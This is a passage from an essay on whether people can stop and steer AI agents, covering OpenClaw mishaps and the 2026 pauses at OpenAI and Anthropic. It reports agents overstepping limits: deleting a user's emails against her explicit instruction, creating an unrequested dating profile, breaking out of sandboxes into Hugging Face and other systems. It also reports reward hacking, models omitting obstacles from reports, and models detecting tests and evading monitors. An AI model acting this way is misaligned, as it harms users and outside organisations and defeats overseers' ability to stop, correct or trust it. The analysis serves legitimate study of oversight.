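Developers have used OpenClaw to build websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep, according to testimonials that Krebs on Security quotes from the security firm Snyk. Freelancers and small businesses have used it to research potential customers. One person in the study by Ma and colleagues was arranging a phone number and a funded debit card for the agent.

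Chinese developers adapted the software to DeepSeek's models and to the messaging apps people use in China, and the technology companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. Some similar work became part of the main program. OpenClaw (2026) lists support for Doubao, a model family from TikTok's owner ByteDance, in its notes for the 21 February version and thanks a contributor by username. A Chinese guide to the software had reached 950,000 views by then, according to Openclaw Newsletter.

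One unusual use was Moltbook, an internet forum for agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to post. An agent joins when its owner tells it to read a page of instructions on the site, and this page is itself a skill. Schlicht said the agents then return about every half hour. He also said he wrote none of the forum's code himself, but described what he wanted to an AI agent, which built it.

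Within a week, Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents, some of which had founded a religion with a giant lobster as its figurehead. The security firm Wiz found that these accounts belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. Reporters also traced many of the most widely shared posts to people who had dictated them or had something to sell. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of how agents behave when nobody directs them. It is better evidence of appropriation, because users had turned a program for handling their own messages into a way to populate a social network about nine weeks after the program's first release. Meta bought Moltbook in March.

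People whose agents used the forum also took a risk that few of them are likely to have assessed. In the forum's first days, an unsecured database allowed anyone to take over any agent on the site and give it commands. Schlicht had to take the forum offline to fix the problem.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue directs alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, so her job is to keep AI systems acting as people intend. For weeks she had let OpenClaw sort a small test inbox, and it had done well. In February 2026 she started using it on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to the post that Willison (2026) reproduces.

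The agent began deleting emails. Yue's screenshots show it running commands to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, with a note to continue until it had cleared all the old messages. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued, and she could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini running it and shut down all its processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

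Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction". A language model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary and continues from there. According to Yue, the summary left out her instruction to wait, so the model's task still included deleting emails but no longer included asking her.

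The weeks of success meant little because the test inbox was too small to fill the window and expose the fault, however long she ran the test. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. A cautious person could easily have made the same mistake, because a trial on unimportant data is normally good practice. But her test inbox was also smaller than her real one, which hid the fault.

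Her explanation fits the way the software works, but outsiders can't confirm it because she published screenshots and no full log. PC Gamer raises the possibility that the episode never happened. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when she later asked whether the agent remembered her rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That answer seems to count against her account, but it is weak evidence of what was in the context window an hour earlier, because she had just restated the rule in her question and a language model can easily produce a confession that fits what it has been told.

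The agent added that it had saved a new rule in its memory, to show the plan and get approval before acting. That may help, since OpenClaw can load saved notes again after a compaction, but the model still has to read the rule and follow it. Gmail also lets an owner give a program permission to read messages but not delete them, which would prevent the damage even if the agent failed to follow the rule. Yue would then have had to delete the emails herself, though, which was the chore she wanted to hand over.

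### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" did not stop it

OpenClaw did have a stop command. According to a reply on X that PC Gamer quotes, the single word "stop" would have aborted the task, though Yue would have had to repeat it if several tasks were waiting. She never sent the word on its own. The program checked for messages that exactly matched a stop phrase and apparently queued everything else for the model as conversation.

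This strictness exists because people also say "stop" in ordinary requests, such as asking an assistant to stop a newsletter, and a program that halted at every mention of the word would be useless. But a person watching their emails disappear writes as they would to another person. The MIT manipulator arm of the 1970s had a stop button, so its operator did not have to word a command.

In version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that" to the list. It also began to accept exclamation marks and stop words in languages including Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. OpenClaw's help pages now also list "stop don't do anything", so all three of Yue's orders would work today. The release notes don't mention her, but the wording and the date make a coincidence unlikely.

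With the new list, her message at 6:01 would probably have halted the agent two minutes before she gave up on the phone. Her first message would still have done nothing, because it was a question. Developers can add phrases after each accident, but they have to guess what frightened people will type.

Yue was fairly lucky, since Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, and it sent more than 500 unwanted messages to his contacts, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Daily Star. Even stopping the agent immediately would not have recalled the messages it had already sent.

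### A dating profile he had not asked for

In the same month, Jack Luo, a computer science student, discovered that his agent had created a dating profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental site where agents look for partners on their owners' behalf. The agent had also begun screening candidates. Luo had set up OpenClaw to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. He said he had not explicitly told the agent to create the profile or screen candidates, and that the profile did not represent him authentically.

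Nothing suggests that Luo's agent had lost an instruction. MoltMatch is a platform for agents, the kind of thing he had told it to explore. His permission was broad enough to cover a step he would have refused if the agent had described it first. Unlike Yue's agent, which broke a clear rule, Luo's did something he had never thought to forbid. A better stop command would not have helped, because he learned of the profile only after it existed.

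Such a profile can also show someone who has no agent, and therefore no settings to change. AFP found at least one profile on MoltMatch that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent.

### Twenty students and an email to a professor

Individual accidents like these get attention because they are dramatic, so they can't show how people ordinarily feel about an agent that acts for them. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything as capable of acting. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales, three of which appear here as averages:

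| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out on every scale in the table. Tasks differed significantly in trust (p = .003) and in the wish to be asked (p < .001). Choosing the file to submit had the highest stakes, yet students were content to let the agent do it without asking, presumably because they could look at the file before handing it in. An email cannot be taken back once the agent sends it, and somebody else reads it.

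In their written comments, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted to see it first. Most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it did something they would not have authorised. The researchers found a milder form in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

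"Unauthorised" is an awkward word for the email, however, because the task was to draft and send it. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The students wanted a second chance to decide, after seeing what their instruction had produced. That is reasonable, since most people reread an important email before sending it. Yue's complaint was different, because she had told her agent to wait.

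The study also did not measure regret directly. The researchers inferred it from the ratings and from answers to a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which prompts people to name a worry. The email was the least successful of the five tasks, so some of the lack of trust may be due to the quality of the writing. The study had only 20 students, all from one department, who did the tasks in the same order and used a version of OpenClaw that sent emails without a preview. The researchers acknowledge that their main result is partly a reaction to that design.

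On the other hand, the students objected even though they knew that the documents were invented and that the email went to a test account. They would probably have objected more if it had gone to a real professor.

Thirteen of the 20 participants asked for stronger confirmation prompts, and 15 asked for better previews. Previews look like the safer choice. A student will read a single email before confirming it, but when an agent asks for confirmation many times a day, approval fatigue sets in and users start approving without reading. The study lasted 45 minutes, which was probably too short to show this effect.

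### Limits set before a run

To study users' experience over a longer period, Ma and colleagues collected 1.1 million Reddit posts, written between 31 January and 26 April 2026, that mentioned OpenClaw by any of its recent names. They kept the 73,093 in which people described using it themselves. They then used the language model GPT-5 mini to label each post with the main value at stake (such as privacy or affordability), the part of the system involved, whether the value had been met, and any consequence the writer reported.

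| What the post reported | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| How well the task went | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| What it cost | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| The work of supervising | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Users were mostly satisfied with what the agent delivered but mostly dissatisfied with the work of supervising it. The labels partly account for this contrast, since people who write about the effort of supervising are usually complaining. Posts about approval steps and other points of intervention were more positive, with the value met in 67.7 percent of them, so users evidently did not object to oversight itself.

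A closer reading of some posts suggests that users objected to permission requests in the middle of the work. One user's Mac mini repeatedly displayed permission requests for things the user had already told the agent to do. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared. Users spoke well of limits they had set before the agent started. One had a standing rule that nothing went out without a person's approval, and another ran the agent on a rented server so that it could not reach personal files.

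This advice is useful, but there is little evidence behind it. One researcher read 240 excerpts for this part of the study, and only 40 of them concerned reviewing and approving the agent's work. The larger counts are of posts, so a few frequent posters may account for much of them, and people who write on Reddit about a three-month-old program are not representative of other people. The model's labels also matched those of human coders less well for some categories than for others.

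Yue's case shows that setting a limit in advance is not always enough. She had also done this, but her limit failed because it existed only as a sentence in the conversation. The rented server is a stronger limit because the agent can't open the files even if it forgets why it is there. The rule about outgoing messages was equally strong if a program enforced it, but not if it was only in the model's instructions. It is unclear from the quoted post which was the case.

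### Free to rewrite it, but not always able to stop it

OpenClaw's owners can change more of their system than anyone in the earlier cases. They can replace the model, edit the agent's memory, write new skills, and alter the source code, including the list of stop phrases. Even so, one exceptionally well-qualified owner spent several minutes unable to stop her agent.

Users need these abilities at different times. They can spend an hour or a month rewriting the program between jobs, but they have to be able to stop it within a second. Someone whose emails are being deleted has no time to edit the source code. A farmer who had put a Model T on blocks to run a saw could change how he used the car and shut off the engine from the same spot. Yue's controls were in a different room from her phone, and all she could do from the phone was message the system she wanted to stop.

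Letting users modify an agent can also make it harder to stop. Each owner combines a model, skills and accounts in a way that perhaps nobody else has, so no one has tested what happens when that particular agent goes wrong. Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX were incomplete, but all the airlines that flew it used the same software.

Openness was only part of the problem, and it also helped. Yue was able to stop the deletions because the agent was running on her own computer, where she could shut down every process. Had it run on a company's servers, she would have depended on whatever stop control the company provided, which might have been a large red button on her phone or nothing at all. Openness also sped up the repair. The developers changed the stop phrases within days, and anyone could read the changes, whereas drivers whose Teslas lost Autosteer when they nudged the wheel had to wait for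 a regulator and a recall.

The paradox therefore results mostly from design. A stop control that bypasses the model, works from wherever the owner is, and needs no particular wording would remove most of it. The bare word "stop" already met the first two conditions. Even a control that met all three would not prevent harm that happens before anyone thinks of stopping, as in Luo's case.

Fewer people also have the power to rewrite than it might seem. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was "far too dangerous" for people who don't know how to run a command line, and most people don't know how. In the study by Ma and colleagues, posts about who could use the software at all had the lowest share of satisfied users, at 42.8 percent.

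Strangers may also gain some control over an owner's agent. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. Krebs on Security reports that an intruder could use these pages to read the owner's passwords and months of private messages, and to filter what the agent showed its owner. The intruder could then steer the agent while hiding some of its activity from the owner. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, warns that in a shared workplace chat the agent may take instructions from anyone in the channel, and that users have to add access controls and approval steps themselves.

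### Restrictions in China and version 2.0

In March 2026 the Chinese authorities moved to keep OpenClaw off office computers in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. They were worried about data leaks, unauthorised deletion and energy use. At the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses built on OpenClaw, and investors looked for firms that might profit from what they called the "lobster trade".

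The two policies are compatible because a bank can't undo a leak of its customers' records, while a start-up that loses its own files mainly hurts itself. But the restrictions only limit who may use the software and where, and don't change its design. Feenberg saw this limitation in policies that treat a technology as something to accept or reject as it is. The restrictions would not have helped Luo or Yue, who were using the software privately.

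Changes to the design have to come from the developers. On 30 August the foundation released version 2.0, which is quicker to install, has a new interface and lets several people share a session. The Register, a technology news site, reports that the sandbox, which limits what untrusted code can reach, is still off by default. The program also stores passwords unencrypted, and shared sessions have no boundary around files or the network.

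Easier installation brings in people who are less likely to know that these settings exist. Ma and colleagues recommend that the software instead arrive with narrow access, which the owner then widens deliberately. NanoClaw, a rival that VentureBeat compared with version 2.0, comes closer to this by building isolation into how each agent runs. At the start, its owners give up some of the access that made OpenClaw popular.

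## AI laboratories in 2026: stopping and restarting their own systems

Summer Yue could stop her agent because it ran on her own computer, and she only had to decide whether she wanted to keep her emails. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had to deal with agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, and then decide whether to keep training more capable models, knowing that rivals might continue if they stopped. The reasons to stop were unusually strong, so if developers can choose the next step in AI at all, that ability should have been visible here.

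### An attack nobody ordered

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained passwords and some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and ran them with weaker safeguards than the versions its customers use. The agents were meant to stay off the internet and work separately. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck began looking for answers in other companies' systems. METR, a research group that examined the incident independently, found that about 700 agents took part. The attack didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI didn't grade the tasks the way the agents had assumed.

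Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later. On 20 July its staff traced the attack to the company's agents, and OpenAI announced this the next day.

OpenAI had stopped and restarted these tests once before. In early July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it, and the company resumed the tests around 8 July, three days before the attack began. One OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet against the rules in late May, but the managers who dealt with the outage didn't understand how the agents had been communicating or why it mattered, so the pause did little good. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face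 breach* (2026) counts the episode among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The second Lion Air crew also lacked information that colleagues had and never passed on.

### What stopped, and for how long

Most of the dates below come from the companies' own publications, mainly OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Astra is OpenAI's most capable line of models.

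| What the company stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July; staff reviewed each job separately | Some restarted fairly quickly, but many Astra jobs were still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
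| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Restarted without internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | A successor came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic: outside security tests of unreleased models | Some weeks in the summer | Restarted by 31 August with new rules for testers |
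| Anthropic: its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Most had restarted by 31 August |

Each company decided on its own pauses, and no court or regulator ordered them. OpenAI's announcement of 18 August doesn't name the person or committee responsible. The company voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later explained that an internal advisory group may review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

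The pause was only partial. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued in August. OpenAI had two separate reasons to slow down that month. One was the Hugging Face attack. The other was that it could not rule out that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra could do this, but judged its safeguards good enough for release. AFP reported that the rollout began two days later, just over seven weeks after the attack.

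The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Detection was much slower in July, when the alarm came eight days after agents first got into Hugging Face and 54 days after one first reached the internet without permission.

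OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity to its new monitors, which raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the point where the agents broke into Hugging Face. The September incident is better evidence that the monitoring works, because engineers who replay an old accident already know what they are looking for.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who get a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the run. Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own post leaves it to the staff, which matters if they are busy or asleep. Still, the rule makes stopping the default when people are unsure. Coding agents in auto mode, by contrast, continue unless the classifier blocks them.

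### Anthropic's pauses, before and after its own incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access enabled, although the models had been told they had none. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by another Claude model, which the institute had deliberately connected to the internet for a test.

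Anthropic stopped outside security tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal tests too. It also paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments. It told Axios that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems where models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). When it reported on this work at the end of August, it was still keeping some environments off until staff had reviewed them by hand or it had a better monitor.

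The same Axios report mentions that about 150 product engineers moved to security and related work while teams stopped building new features. According to Anthropic, the effort began in early April, before the summer's incidents, and most teams were back at their usual work by early summer.

Anthropic had made other stops earlier that year. In February it discarded three days of training on one model, which had learned to win rewards without doing its tasks properly, a failure known as reward hacking. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. These stops are less well known than the summer's pauses, but they are better evidence of steering because no public accident had forced the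 company to make them.

They didn't prevent the accidents, though. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning about a training environment as a false alarm, and the environment stayed in use. Similarly, testers approved dangerous commands for a coding agent. Anthropic also concedes that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the summer's incidents.

Anthropic then tested how much faulty training environments matter by deliberately training a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the decision to pause training as well as testing, because a laboratory that repairs only its test systems may keep training models to behave in the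 same way. But Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training was the only cause.

### Pressure to stop and pressure to carry on

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a developer who stops to add safeguards may leave AI development to others who haven't added them. The old pledge was never binding, since Anthropic could revise it at any time, but it set a condition in advance that outsiders could check.

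By the end of August, some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for greater coordination over the speed of development. Anthropic said that a company can pace itself by putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that protecting the whole field from a race requires government and industry to act together.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks has time to keep up. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that commercial incentives could turn the competition into a race to the bottom. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating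 internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that development needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

The companies still had reasons to hurry after this agreement. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition had driven much of their progress and both were heading for what could be record stock-market listings. OpenAI then postponed its listing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found no assurance that either company would take enough time before moving on. Several of OpenAI's senior safety and ethics staff had also recently left.

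The total cost of the pauses is hard to estimate. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company seeking a valuation above a trillion dollars. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it watches. The delay may have cost more than either the investigation or the monitoring, but OpenAI has published no figure for it.

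The American government mostly pushed for speed. President Donald Trump wanted to keep the country's lead over China, and said in late September that it would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might therefore object to a restart but be unable to prevent it.

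Some members of Congress wanted more than the companies' own pauses. After the summer's incidents, Rep. Lieu's office promoted a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. No such law was in place when the companies paused their systems.

### Since October

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October. Three days earlier, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement-learning run is safe before continuing it. A full "safety case", of the kind other safety-critical industries use, was still an aspiration.

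During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and the company fixed these before it resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no trivially easy route to the internet that would also hide the agents' activity from the monitors. This claim is fairly modest, but it is more credible than a promise that no route exists.

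Outsiders could check only some of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

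OpenAI explained in September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company wanted it to be better at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

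Whether the new model meets the standard is debatable. OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.2 Astra about as well behaved as the original GPT-6 Astra on most measures, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults that led the company to hold back GPT-6.1. The tests compared the new model only with GPT-6, so it may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1.

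In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi is more worried that the model shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, and in some tests is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If so, good results before release are weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's earlier finding that GPT-6 Astra never went after forbidden targets in a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards.

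In late November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable but also harder to control, and might never reach the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays the report, says the options under discussion include keeping future models inside the laboratories and halting the training of stronger ones. Neither company had decided on a general halt. OpenAI released another version of GPT-6.2 Sol, a sister model, the day before the report appeared. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

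On 30 November the heads of both companies made new proposals within hours of each other. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises Amodei's suggestions for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models, and the government could block models that independent testers found unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still thinks stopping altogether is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, thinks slowing down is not enough.

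Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, but the two men left open who would enforce them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Such limits also need a way to measure capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. A rival accused of exceeding the limit could therefore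 dispute the measurement.

### Could they have done otherwise?

The argument that these companies were steering is based on what they gave up. OpenAI interrupted its training during a close race and shelved a model its main rival would have had to respond to, whereas Ellul expected the more efficient method to win every time. The pauses also led to a change of design that has outlasted the emergency, though not yet by long. Seven weeks after the September pause ended, OpenAI still regarded training without live internet access as the responsible approach, although access would have been convenient.

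Toner argued that pacing means taking as long as it takes to reach a reasonable standard of safety, so a pause isn't inadequate just because it is short. Two weeks may be plenty for a repair that takes ten days. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it had met it. Three weeks after the company restarted its largest run in August, another model reached the internet from inside its systems. Boeing's reminder to pilots likewise didn't prevent a second 737 MAX crash. OpenAI's September incident was far less serious, and the new monitoring caught it, so the August work had achieved something, but the company had again restarted before its isolation was good enough.

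A sceptic can also argue that the pauses prove little because they were partly in the companies' commercial interest. A company that sells agents to businesses doesn't want them to be known for breaking into other businesses' systems. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they expect carelessness to harm careless firms. But the commercial motive is less reassuring for harms that come slowly or fall on people who aren't customers. The attack on Hugging Face was public, had an identifiable victim and required repairs that took weeks. A company might behave differently if stopping meant falling a year behind.

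The companies' own arguments partly support the sceptic. OpenAI complains that it had to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* concludes that no AI company would put safety first if its competitors ignored common rules. That conclusion is too strong, because OpenAI had just paused without any common rules. A more careful claim would be that each further week of a pause is harder to justify to investors and staff while rivals are still training. A company that asks for regulation also isn't only admitting weakness, since rules can burden its smaller competitors more than they burden it.

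On balance, developers can stop particular runs and cancel particular releases. It was easier for OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra than to retire GPT-4o because the public had not come to depend on the new model, as Collingridge's dilemma would lead one to expect. The evidence that developers can set the pace of the field is much weaker. All the pauses with known dates lasted weeks, the companies could end them as they liked, and more capable models followed. Hugging Face and the other organisations whose systems the agents reached had no part in deciding when the work could resume.

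A harder test would be for a company to pause before any accident and stay paused while a competitor overtakes it. Anthropic's delay to the first stage of training its next model comes closest. Amodei puts the delay at six weeks or more, and the company says no incident prompted it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two weeks before the announcement, so the delay could plausibly have hurt Anthropic's competitive position. But Anthropic had not published the original schedule, so only its staff can tell how much later the training will start.

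## Is steering an autonomous system a different kind of control?

OpenAI took days to find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A shopkeeper might take as long to find out that the night staff had been stealing from the shop next door, so the delay alone doesn't show that supervising an AI agent is a new kind of control. If it is the same kind of control as supervising employees, the existing remedies should work once people apply them properly; otherwise, better management won't be enough.

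### The case for a difference of degree

Supervising an autopilot or a coding agent is much like steering a horse, a regiment or an employee. A rider chooses the direction and the pace, and the horse decides where to put its feet. A general orders a regiment to hold a bridge without directing each soldier's movements. An employer hands over a whole project and hears about it at the end of the month. Horses sometimes bolt and employees sometimes pad their expenses, but most people would still say that the rider and the employer are in control.

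Economists have long studied how a company can set pay so that its employees act in its interest. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares a person and a robot to a company and its employee. The robot is easier to direct than an employee in one way, because it has no interests of its own that conflict with the person's. The robot is still hard to instruct, because nobody can write down in advance what a machine should do in every situation, just as no employment contract covers everything that might come up at work.

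Software also allows some kinds of control that no manager has over an employee. Developers can restore an earlier version of a system, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within about a day. They can also run the same agent through the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time.

But the comparison leaves out how much a good subordinate contributes. A horse doesn't want to fall into a ditch, so the rider doesn't have to watch every step. A human assistant told to clear out an inbox knows to keep the signed contract, and would be embarrassed or fired for deleting it. Wages, laws and reputations work because they affect something the subordinate already cares about. Nobody can fine an AI agent, and it is unclear what a reprimand would do beyond adding text to its context window.

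### What might be new

An agent that can run commands can do almost anything a computer can do, while an autopilot moves a few control surfaces. This wider range of actions is a weak argument for a difference in kind, because an employee with a company credit card and a telephone also has an open range of actions. The usual remedy of granting only the access a job needs works for both.

Speed is a better argument. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the belief that a machine must remain subject to its makers because nothing comes out of it that they didn't put in. He conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they would be too slow. After 10 to 20 hours of learning and play, a draughts program of the time could beat the man who had programmed it. If people work out what a machine is doing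 only after it has finished, their criticism comes too late to affect the result.

For example, suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute and its supervisor can check four. After an hour, 960 actions are waiting, and the supervisor needs another four hours to read them. The stop button works throughout, but for most of that time the supervisor has no particular reason to press it. Wiener compared such a lack of information to ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. He thought it could be as disabling as paralysis.

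Wiener's other example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, is much slower. Its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Control depends on how quickly people learn of the harm compared with how quickly it builds up, so even a slow machine can be out of control. The difference between steering an autonomous system and controlling a tool is therefore one of degree, and people can reduce it by making the machine wait. They often don't want to, because they bought it for its speed. Wiener advised people who can't interrupt a machine in time to be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

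Autonomous systems also change through training. Employees learn too, but one at a time, so a bad habit picked up in one office doesn't appear in every other office overnight. When a company replaces a model, all its users encounter the new behavior at once, as they did when OpenAI trained on ratings. A supervisor's months of experience with one version are therefore an uncertain guide to the next.

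The last difference is that a system may respond to attempts to correct it, though this also has an old precedent. Wiener pointed out that slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher dominating the less intelligent Roman who owned him. Employees also hide mistakes from auditors, but an auditor knows enough about what people want and fear to guess where they will hide things, and nobody has a comparable account of a trained model.

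More supervisors and more time would help people oversee a system that can take many kinds of action, works quickly or is updated with new versions. They would help much less if the system behaves differently when it detects a test, because extra watching would mostly show how it behaves while people watch. This problem is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind between steering autonomous systems and controlling tools. How serious it is depends on whether designers can build a machine that has no reason to resist correction.

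### A machine that gains by letting people stop it

Almost any goal gives a machine some reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody has programmed it to value its own survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues looked for conditions under which this reason disappears.

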